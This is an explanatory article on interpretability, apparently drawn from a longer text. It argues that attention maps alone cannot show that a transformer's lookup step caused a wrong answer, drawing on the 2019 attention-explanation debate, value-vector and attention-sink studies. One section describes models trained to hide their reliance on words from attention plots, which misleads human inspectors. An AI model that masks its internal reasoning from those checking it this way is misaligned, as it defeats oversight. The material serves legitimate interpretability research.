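# Why attention weights alone cannot show that a lookup step caused an error

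## Lookup steps in a transformer, and what it means to blame one for an error

Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that set how much each earlier piece of a text contributes to the processing of the current piece. They are easy to extract and plot, so people who investigate a model's mistakes often start with them. When a model answers a question wrongly, the plot may show one of its parts concentrating on the wrong word, but the plot alone cannot show that this misdirected lookup caused the error. To understand why, we need a rough picture of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, and a clear idea of what it means to say that a step caused an error.

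### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original design, often thousands today). The vector starts as a stored representation of that token.

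The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors and adds it back to them, so the vector at each position accumulates the output of every layer so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) builds its account of the transformer around the residual stream because addition makes each layer's contribution easy to track.

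Each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head gathers information from other positions into the current one. BERT, an early transformer that is very small by today's standards, has 144 heads.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. Because every component added its output to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum with one term per component (leaving aside a rescaling step that most models apply at the end). A head therefore contributes a small share of the answer directly through its own term, and it can also act indirectly by changing what later components read.

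### The two jobs of a head

For a single head working at position $i$, the computation is:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position $i$, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, which is either $i$ or an earlier position. The sums stop at $i$ because the model cannot read ahead. The four $W$s are matrices whose values were fixed by training. Multiplying $x_i$ by $W_Q$ gives the query, a vector that represents the kind of information to look up for the current position. Multiplying $x_j$ by $W_K$ gives the key, a vector that represents the kind of information available at position $j$. The score $s_{ij}$, or query-key match, is the dot product of these two vectors divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where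 $d$ is the number of entries in each. The dot product is large when the vectors point the same way, and the division keeps the scores in a moderate range.

The middle formula, the softmax, turns scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Two positions with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third position with a score of 1 lowers the first weight to about 0.58, although the first position has not changed. Because the weights must sum to 1, a low weight may only mean that something else matched better.

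The last formula shows how the head uses the weights. Multiplying $x_j$ by $W_V$ gives the value, and the output projection $W_O$ maps the value back into the residual stream's space. The product $x_j W_V W_O$ is the transformed value vector, which is what the head would add from position $j$ if it put its full weight there. The head's actual output is the weighted sum of these vectors.

An attention head's query and key determine where it reads, and its value and output projection determine what it passes on. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) named these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, the terms most researchers now use, and described them as "largely independent computations" (quoted in McCormick, 2025). Replacing a head's value matrix would leave its attention weights in that layer unchanged.

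An attention map plots only the weights $a_{ij}$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that each position's contribution is a weight multiplied by a transformed value vector, which the map leaves out. The omission is understandable because, as Oskin (2026) remarks in *Legible-by-Construction*, anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, while the value is a dense vector whose individual numbers need not match anything a person could name.

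### What counts as a lookup

Consider this prompt, in which the dots stand for unrelated text:

> code = red ... code = blue. What is the code?

The right answer is "blue", and the model answers "red". The prompt is a small example of an error that researchers have studied at length. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that repeatedly reassign one variable, with filler lines in between, and ask for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost perfect when there were no reassignments and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models handle more reassignments before they fail.

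To answer "blue", the model has to bring a value from an earlier position to the final one. Here, a lookup step means one or more heads fetching a particular item from an earlier position for use in the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most fully worked-out description of such a step. In its account, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at the earlier position next to the content that may be needed later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, ends up at the position where the content is needed. The pointer forms the query and the address forms the key. When the two match, attention copies the payload to the pointer's position.

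They tested Llama-3-70B on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes. They swapped internal states between stories and found that the final position held the pointer from about layer 34 to layer 52 and the drink itself only after layer 56, so the fetch happened in between. They ran these experiments on 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so the results describe a lookup that works and don't show what goes wrong when one fails.

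In the code prompt, the pointer would amount to "the value of code". Both "red" and "blue" match that address, so something else, such as a trace of which assignment came last, has to make "blue" the stronger match.

The answer gap measures which answer the model favors, and by how much. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here "blue" minus "red". The gap is negative in the failed run, where the model processes this prompt, and positive in a successful run, where it processes a matched prompt that it gets right.

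### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose an investigator plots the weights for the failed run, finds a head in a late layer with 0.7 of its weight on "red", and writes that the lookup caused the error. That sentence contains at least five claims:

1. The head attended to the wrong place.
2. It passed on the wrong content, so that what it added to the residual stream favoured "red".
3. That content reached the answer. Later layers did not cancel it or ignore it.
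4. The answer would have been right had the lookup gone otherwise.
5. No other component would have produced the same error.

The attention map is evidence about the first claim only, and it cannot establish even that claim by itself. To say that a head attended to the wrong place, we need to know where it attends in successful runs. Guo and colleagues found that conflicting updates pull attention towards old values even when the model answers correctly. A head that puts 0.7 of its weight on "red" in a failed run might put about as much there in a successful one, in which case its attention does not distinguish failure from success.

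The second claim depends on the transformed value vector, which the attention map omits. It also depends on what the position holds by the time the head reads it, which may not be the word printed there. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied statements that a later sentence corrects. The overridden value kept influencing later predictions in eight of nine models, and in most models the positions after the original statement carried that influence. If the same holds for the code prompt, a head could attend to the second assignment and still retrieve some information about "red".

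To check the third claim, one has to follow the head's output through the remaining layers, and a plot of that head's attention weights contains no information about them. The fourth claim is about what would have happened if the head had fetched "blue", which even a detailed record of the failed run doesn't include.

The fifth claim is easy to confuse with the fourth, but a small calculation shows the difference. Suppose two heads both fetch "red". Head A lowers the answer gap by 3, head B lowers it by 2, nothing else affects it, and the contributions add. The gap is −5, and the model answers "red". Redirecting A to fetch "blue" makes it raise the gap by 3 instead. The gap becomes +1 and the answer is right, so the fourth claim holds for A. But removing A's contribution entirely leaves the gap at −2. The model still answers "red" because B alone is enough to produce the error, so the fifth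 claim fails for A.

If the two numbers are exchanged, so that A is at 2 and B is at 3, redirecting A only brings the gap to −1. A test of A alone then finds no change in the answer, even though A fetched the wrong value and pushed towards it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this kind of situation overdetermination. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, tests that change one at a time systematically miss them. The fifth claim is probably the one investigators most often leave unstated, and it is the hardest to establish because it is about every component they did not examine.

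### Other explanations of the same answer

The investigator's plot is also compatible with quite different stories about where the error arose.

Earlier layers may never have encoded the right value. They have to record, at or near "blue", that this word is a value of the code and that it replaces the previous one. If they fail to, the late head's query has nothing to match at "blue", and its weight goes to "red" because that is the best match available. The head then works as it should on bad input. An attention map shows the weights but not what caused them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about Aunt Sally with "Sally", and an earlier analysis had traced the answer to attention on the first "Sally". The paper rejects that as "not a useful explanation",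 since the question is why the model attended there and not somewhere else.

The other possibility, and the one the investigator has in mind, is that the model encoded the right value but failed to select it. There is good evidence that this happens. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) first set aside errors in which the model produced something other than a candidate value, such as a punctuation mark. In one of their tasks, which assigns values to two different keys and asks for the first, the remaining errors, where the model chose the wrong candidate, made up 65 to 100% of the total, depending on the model and the distance. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, on those errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe recovered the correct value from the final layer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.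 This is strong evidence against the first explanation for those prompts. However, it does not show which head was responsible, and a value that a trained classifier can extract is not necessarily in a form that the model's later layers can use.

A third possibility is that the model selected the right value but a later step overrode it. One head brings "blue" to the final position, and then a feed-forward network or another head in a later layer adds more in favour of "red". The head with 0.7 of its attention weight on "red" could be responsible, or its output could have little effect. Either way, the lookup that retrieved "blue" worked and doesn't need repair.

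An error may also have no single origin. Dozens of components might each lower the answer gap slightly, none by enough to change the answer. Even simple behaviour can be spread out like this. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to switch off the completion of "Sally". They suspect the number is so high partly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. In such cases, the head with the most striking attention map may contribute no more to the error than many heads with unremarkable maps.

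### Observing and intervening

Attention maps and probes are observations of what happened inside the model during a run. An intervention changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the answer. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place observations and interventions on the first two rungs of a ladder of causal questions. The third rung is for what would have happened on one particular input had something been different. They hold that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. By this standard, the investigator's plot, which is first-rung evidence, is not enough to establish the fourth claim, a third-rung claim about this prompt and this wrong answer.

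Research on attention moved from looking to intervening largely after a dispute in 2019 over whether the weights explain anything, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Two kinds of intervention do most of the work:

- Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another, for example from a successful run into a failed one, to see how the answer changes.
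- Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, with an average, or with a value from an unrelated prompt.

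## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Before 2019, researchers often plotted a model's attention weights and read the plot as an account of why the model gave its answer. Several papers that year tested this practice and disagreed about the results. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network design older than the transformer. It reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a vector, the hidden state, at each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average. This design is about the easiest case for reading weights as an explanation, because each text has only one set of them.

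Part of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one accurately describes how the model reached its output. A plot that highlights "terrible" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word. Showing that a lookup step caused an error requires a faithful explanation.

### Different weights, same prediction

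Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested for both properties in text classification, question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

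To test the first property, they compared the weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measure is how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, for telling baseball posts from hockey posts, to 0.47, for spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. In a simpler model without the recurrent network, where each hidden state depends only on its own word, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

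This contrast suggests that the trouble lies in how a BiLSTM mixes information across words. Every word in the text can influence every hidden state, so a weight on the state at "goal" is not simply a weight on the word "goal". Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither comparison measure is a gold standard and that many irrelevant words may add noise to τ. However, the two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, which noise alone would not explain.

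To test the second property, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. Often the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). For many texts, they found weights that differed from the original ones by nearly the maximum possible amount.

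Their best-known example is a negative movie review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The model scored it 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, and its attention plot highlights "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", and held the rest of the model fixed, the score stayed at 0.01. A reader would attribute the score to "waste" from the first plot and to "was" from the second, and they argue that the two words cannot both be responsible.

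The arithmetic of a two-class model shows how this can happen:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, c_t\Big), \qquad c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ is the classifier's own weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Each hidden state contributes a single number, $c_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. If the states at "waste" and "was" both had a $c_t$ of about −4.6, putting all the weight on either one would give a score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights on this review changed the score by a median of only 0.006, which suggests that most of its hidden states already indicated "negative", so it hardly mattered which of them received the most attention.

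The positive diabetes cases were an exception. A few words in a discharge summary are almost enough to make the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction substantially. A lookup like the one in the code prompt is probably more like these cases than like the movie review, because the right value and a wrong value are in different places.

### Removing the most attended items

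In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights ranked the hidden states, not the original words, by their importance to the decision. They took trained classifiers that sorted texts into five or ten classes, set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Removing the single highest weight changed the class in only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. The researchers had expected the class to change more often, because these models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. The weights did carry some information, since removing the highest one usually shifted the output probabilities more than removing a random one.

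They then removed items one at a time, in order of attention, until the class changed, and compared this with other orderings. Removing items in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often changed the class sooner. For every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking changed it sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking therefore missed smaller sets of items that were enough to change the decision.

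Serrano and Smith offer an explanation for why removing a single item rarely changed the output. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. This is another case of overdetermination, so the top item may have mattered even where removing it changed nothing.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had overridden the weights after training, separately for each text. In a working model, trained parameters compute the weights, and the rest of the network learns alongside those parameters. Finding weights that would preserve one prediction does not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second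 does not make the first false.

They proposed four tests, which they ran on BiLSTM classifiers:

1. Fix the weights so that every word gets the same share, and see whether the model gets worse.
2. Train the same model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and see whether they help it.
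4. Train a whole model to reproduce the original predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible from the original ones.

The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, for the tasks on which Wiegreffe and Pinter ran all four tests.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
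|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentence sentiment | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two other tasks, involving news stories and newsgroup posts, using equal attention weights lowered the BiLSTM's score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second test showed that for some texts the weights varied a good deal between training runs, so the differences that Jain and Wallace found seem less remarkable.

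The third test is the best evidence for treating attention weights as explanations. The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model on every task, while the adversarial weights from the fourth test made it worse on two tasks and were far less useful than the BiLSTM's on a third. Learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. But this test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, which doesn't establish that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on them.

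The fourth test partly supports the other side. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with similar accuracy and substantially different weights, although the differences were less extreme than when each text could have its own weights. They concluded that attention can serve as a plausible explanation, but that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful one. On diagnosing errors, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an answer can have several explanations, but an investigator who blames one lookup is claiming that it caused the error, which is a stronger claim than that it belongs in some reasonable account of the answer.

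### Models trained to hide their attention

Jain and Wallace changed the weights of trained models. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, instead trained models to produce misleading weights on their own. They chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

$A$ is the total attention on the chosen words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the words get no attention and grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1.

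One of their experiments used BERT, a transformer, to classify movie reviews. Each review came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, so only the review could reveal the right label. Ordinary BERT reached 90.8% accuracy, and the head that attended most to the review gave it 96.2% of its attention. After training with the penalty, accuracy was 90.7%, but every head gave the review less than 0.01% of its attention. With the review deleted, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. The retrained model must therefore have used words that it seemed to ignore, judging by its attention weights.

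Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that simpler models did this. A BiLSTM that identified a person's gender from pronouns stayed over 99% accurate even when they set the weights on the pronouns to zero, because it had already passed the information to neighbouring hidden states. A model without recurrent connections could not pass information this way. Instead, its vectors for the pronouns grew much longer during training, so a tiny weight multiplied by a long vector still affected the prediction.

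They also showed attention plots to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced a model's guess at a person's occupation. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although the models relied on gender in both cases. They still rated the manipulated plots almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). Although the study was very small, it gives a clear example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

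These experiments show that a model can use a word even when it gives that word a low attention weight. They do not show that the weights are usually misleading in ordinary language models, because nobody trains those models with such a penalty.

### What carries over to transformers

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers they reviewed, the goal was to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed for that. Some multiply the gradient for each word by the word's input vector, and others delete a word and measure the change in the prediction. Most saliency methods account for the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in it.

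This is a good argument for the goal they describe, though saliency has problems too. Deleting a word can create a text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. Saliency also doesn't measure whether a lookup caused an error. On the code prompt, it might well show that the word "red" mattered to the answer "red", but it would not identify which component fetched the word or whether the model had failed to encode "blue".

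Bastings and Filippova also doubted that text classification was the right test. Earlier work had found that random weights barely affect text classifiers, while equal weights make a translation model much worse. Looking up a variable's current value seems closer to translation, since the model must pick out one position among several, so we shouldn't assume that shuffling a lookup head's weights would leave the answer unchanged. Serrano and Smith add that their measure may not suit language models, because there are so many possible outputs in a whole vocabulary that almost any disturbance might change the top answer.

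We can therefore learn little about transformers from the exact 2019 figures, but the reasons behind those figures still apply. In a transformer, a head in a late layer takes in vectors that many earlier heads have altered, and the same information can reach the answer through several heads. The BERT experiment shows that, in a model with 12 layers, the attention weight on a token may not match how much the model uses that token.

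Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review restates the critical side and adds evidence from studies that removed heads from transformers. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important, and removing some prominent heads made almost no difference. Kadem and Zheng still consider attention plots useful for suggesting hypotheses that interventions can then test. That seems right, and even the harshest of the 2019 results doesn't rule out this use.

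### Weights as predictors of error

The best argument for attention weights is that they can help predict when a model is wrong. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2 models factual questions, such as what year a particular basketball player was born. They measured the attention from the final position to the player's name in every head and layer, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these weights whether the answer would be right.

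They scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing scores 0.5). On the basketball questions, the smallest model's attention weights scored 0.81 and its confidence in its answer scored 0.82. On questions about citizenship, the weights scored 0.71 and confidence only 0.51. For the two smaller models, weights from the first half of the layers were usually enough, so a developer could stop an answer early if it was likely to be wrong.

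Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, applied a similar idea to models that summarise a document or answer questions about it. For each head, they compared the average weight on the document with the average weight on the text the model had just written:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{document}}}{A_{\text{document}} + A_{\text{new text}}}$$

A classifier trained on these ratios distinguished supported passages from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.9, roughly matching classifiers trained on the model's full hidden states. On a task it wasn't trained on, it still scored 0.82 to 0.85 on passages that annotators had already marked out, but only 0.66 when the text was split into fixed-size chunks.

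More recently, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, extended this by training a monitor on attention maps and token probabilities from some language models and applying it to others without retraining. Across 16 models and six datasets, the monitor beat the other methods they tried at detecting invented content and successful jailbreaks, by up to 14 AUROC points.

The design of this monitor also shows that predicting an error is different from diagnosing it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and found a correlation of only 0.04. They therefore designed the monitor so that relabelling the heads within a layer should not affect its score. That helps it work on new models, but its warning does not identify which head, if any, caused the error.

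### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Attention weights and errors can be correlated because a third factor affects both. In the basketball questions, an obvious candidate is how much the model knows about the player. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models answer more accurately about well-known players, and that attention weights predict how well known a player is (a rank correlation of at least 0.65).

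A made-up example shows how strong the resulting pattern can be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous players and gets 80% right, and 100 about obscure players and gets 20% right. It attends strongly to the name in 90 of the famous cases and 10 of the obscure ones. Suppose also that attention has no effect on the answer. The model will be right in 74% of the cases with strong attention and 26% of the cases with weak attention. The weights therefore predict errors well, but increasing them would not correct any.

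In the real data, the smallest model's attention weights predicted errors on the basketball questions better than the player's fame did (0.81 against 0.74). Fame as the researchers measured it, by counting links to pages about the player, therefore does not fully explain why the weights predict errors. The difference could mean that weak attention causes some errors, or that attention is a finer measure of what the model knows than a count of links. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing the attention, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues left to future work.

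Low attention can also result from an error. The lookback ratio is an average over a whole passage. Once a model has written an invented detail, it may attend to that detail while writing the next few words, which would lower the ratio after the mistake.

Chuang and colleagues used their classifier to reduce errors, but this does not show that attention caused them. Their method has the model write eight candidate continuations at a time and keeps the one that the classifier rates most reliable. The share of accurate summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. However, the method only selects among finished candidates and never changes where the model attends. Any good predictor of errors can improve answers this way, whatever causes the errors. A classifier that judged only the text, without access to attention, raised the share to 59.0%.

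*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) clearly shows the gap between marking an error and causing it. The researchers gave small language models transcripts of tasks that a team of AI agents had failed, and each model had to name the earliest step responsible for the failure. They looked for "locator heads", which attend most strongly from the final position to the step that human annotators had blamed, and "writer heads", which contribute most directly to the step number that the model gives as its answer.

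They then connected the locator heads to the writer heads by finding the step that most of the selected locator heads attended to and adding a vector for that step's number to the writer heads. On the shorter transcripts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 30%, from 14% with the best prompt. Most other models improved too, though the percentages suggest that the test sets had only 63 short and 28 long transcripts.

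The locator heads are in the model that reads the transcript, not in the agents that failed, so their attention to the faulty step cannot have caused the failure. When the reading model names the wrong step, these heads may not be the cause of that error either. The improvement suggests that in some transcripts they were already attending to the right step when the model answered incorrectly, so an attention map of them would show a successful lookup.

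Zheng and colleagues intervened on the writer heads, not the locators. They read the locators' weights from outside the model and calculated the added vector themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the model normally uses what the locators pass on. They selected the locators only for how often their attention matched the annotators' label, and did not report what happens to the answer when the locators are removed or made to attend elsewhere.

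## What a head passes on: value vectors and the output projection

An attention head's output depends on both its attention weights and the vectors they multiply. A position with a small weight can therefore contribute most of the output, even when another position gets most of the weight and contributes almost nothing. To find out whether a misdirected head pushed the model towards a wrong answer, an investigator has to know the length and direction of those vectors.

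### The weight is one factor of two

Position $j$ adds $a_{ij}\,t_j$ to the head's output, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $t_j = v_j W_O$ is the transformed value vector, computed from the value vector $v_j$. The length of this contribution is the weight times the length of $t_j$. If all the transformed vectors in a head had the same length, ranking positions by weight would also rank them by the size of their contributions. The more these lengths vary, the more the two rankings can differ.

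Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and averaging 122 tokens. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that many heads give this token very large weights, yet changing those weights did not affect BERT's guesses at missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues found a likely reason. At the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to have the shortest vectors there, and its contributions were generally small despite the large weights. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary words, so a high weight on an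 ordinary word gives almost no indication of its vector's length.

Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. The researchers ranked words from most to least frequent and found that this rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Without punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors, which an attention map does not show.

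Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to a German word, once by the highest weight and once by the longest weighted vector. They then compared the matches with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using weighted vectors, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. Much of the improvement came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which received large weights but had short vectors.

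These figures are for the English word the model had just read. When the researchers instead aligned the word the model was about to write, the layer with the longest weighted vectors had an error rate of 83%. A long weighted vector shows that a head contributed a lot, but not necessarily the information an investigator is looking for.

### Attention sinks

Current language models show a similar pattern, most often at the first token of a text. Researchers call a position an attention sink if it receives a large share of the attention from many other positions even though it has little relevant content. Sinks are useful because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head with no relevant information to retrieve needs somewhere to put its weight.

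The first token attracts this weight because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. But a query-key match depends on the angle between the two vectors as well as on their lengths, so the match is strong even though the key is short.

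In five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value vector typically had 0.05 to 0.30 times the length of an ordinary one in the same head. A short derivation in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows what follows from this. A weighted sum of vectors cannot be longer than the weighted sum of their lengths:

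$$\Big\|\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big\| \;\le\; \sum_j a_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a vector of length 0.2 and the rest on vectors of length 4. Its output is at most 0.58 long, so it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Researchers call this a no-op (short for "no operation"). Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that no-ops help models avoid over-mixing, in which attention blends the information at different positions too thoroughly.

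Heavy attention to the first token may suggest that a head is idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 14 models from three families. They compared 12 ways of scoring heads as inactive by setting the selected heads' outputs to zero and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

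For most models, the best score for identifying inactive heads was the length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. Scoring heads by their attention to the first token missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads on average. It overlooks, for example, a head that spreads its weight over several positions with short value vectors. Even for telling whether a head is doing anything, then, its output is a better guide than its attention map.

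Some sinks do pass something on. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both sinks that pass on very little and sinks that pass something on in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. In one model, some sinks had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, which fits a no-op. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which the researchers call broadcasting. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in an attention map.

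Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero changed the model's final representations very little, while zeroing a broadcasting sink's value vector changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with one from another image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so most of what the sink broadcast was not specific to the image.

A short value vector can still be important. Fesser and colleagues found that removing the attention to a no-op sink caused much more disruption than removing the sink's value. The sink's weight had to go to other positions, whose vectors were not short. Something similar may happen in language models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the start token can badly damage models trained with it, even though many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

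A sink's value vector may also matter because so many positions receive it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes it as a shared bias that the head adds to every token's output. Rotating the head outputs at other positions towards this vector improved performance, which suggests that its direction carries information.

### Deleting positions from memory

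Research on saving memory offers a practical test of how well attention weights measure importance. As a language model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and developers can shrink it through eviction, which means deleting the entries for positions that seem to matter least. Each eviction rule relies on an assumption about which positions matter, and the model's performance after the deletion tests that assumption.

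Many rules for deleting positions from the cache rank them by attention weight alone. *CriticalKV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on how much a deletion can change a head's output depends on the weight multiplied by the length of the transformed value vector. Its rule reserves part of the cache for the positions with the highest weights and fills the rest according to this product. Compared with using weights alone, this reduced the change in output in over 92% of the heads of a Llama model. It also cut the performance lost to compression by more than half, averaged over 29 datasets.

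Multiplying attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors does not always help. *KVCompose* (2025) found that it brought only modest gains for Qwen models and clearly harmed Llama-3.1-8B, even though the vectors differed in length by a factor of up to about 100. The method kept attention weights alone as its criterion.

The product of weight and length may fall short because deleting a position does more than remove its term from the sum. The remaining weights must again sum to 1, so they all increase. If $o$ is the head's output and $p$ is the weight on position $j$, the change from deleting $j$ is:

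$$\frac{o - p\,t_j}{1-p} - o \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,(o - t_j)$$

The first fraction is the new output, which is the old one with position $j$ removed and the remaining weights scaled up to sum to 1. The change depends on the difference between $t_j$ and the head's output, not on the length of $t_j$ alone. If $t_j$ equals the output, deleting the position changes nothing, however long the vector is. If $t_j$ is zero and $p$ is 0.6, the output becomes 2.5 times as long, which is why removing the attention to an empty sink can be so disruptive.

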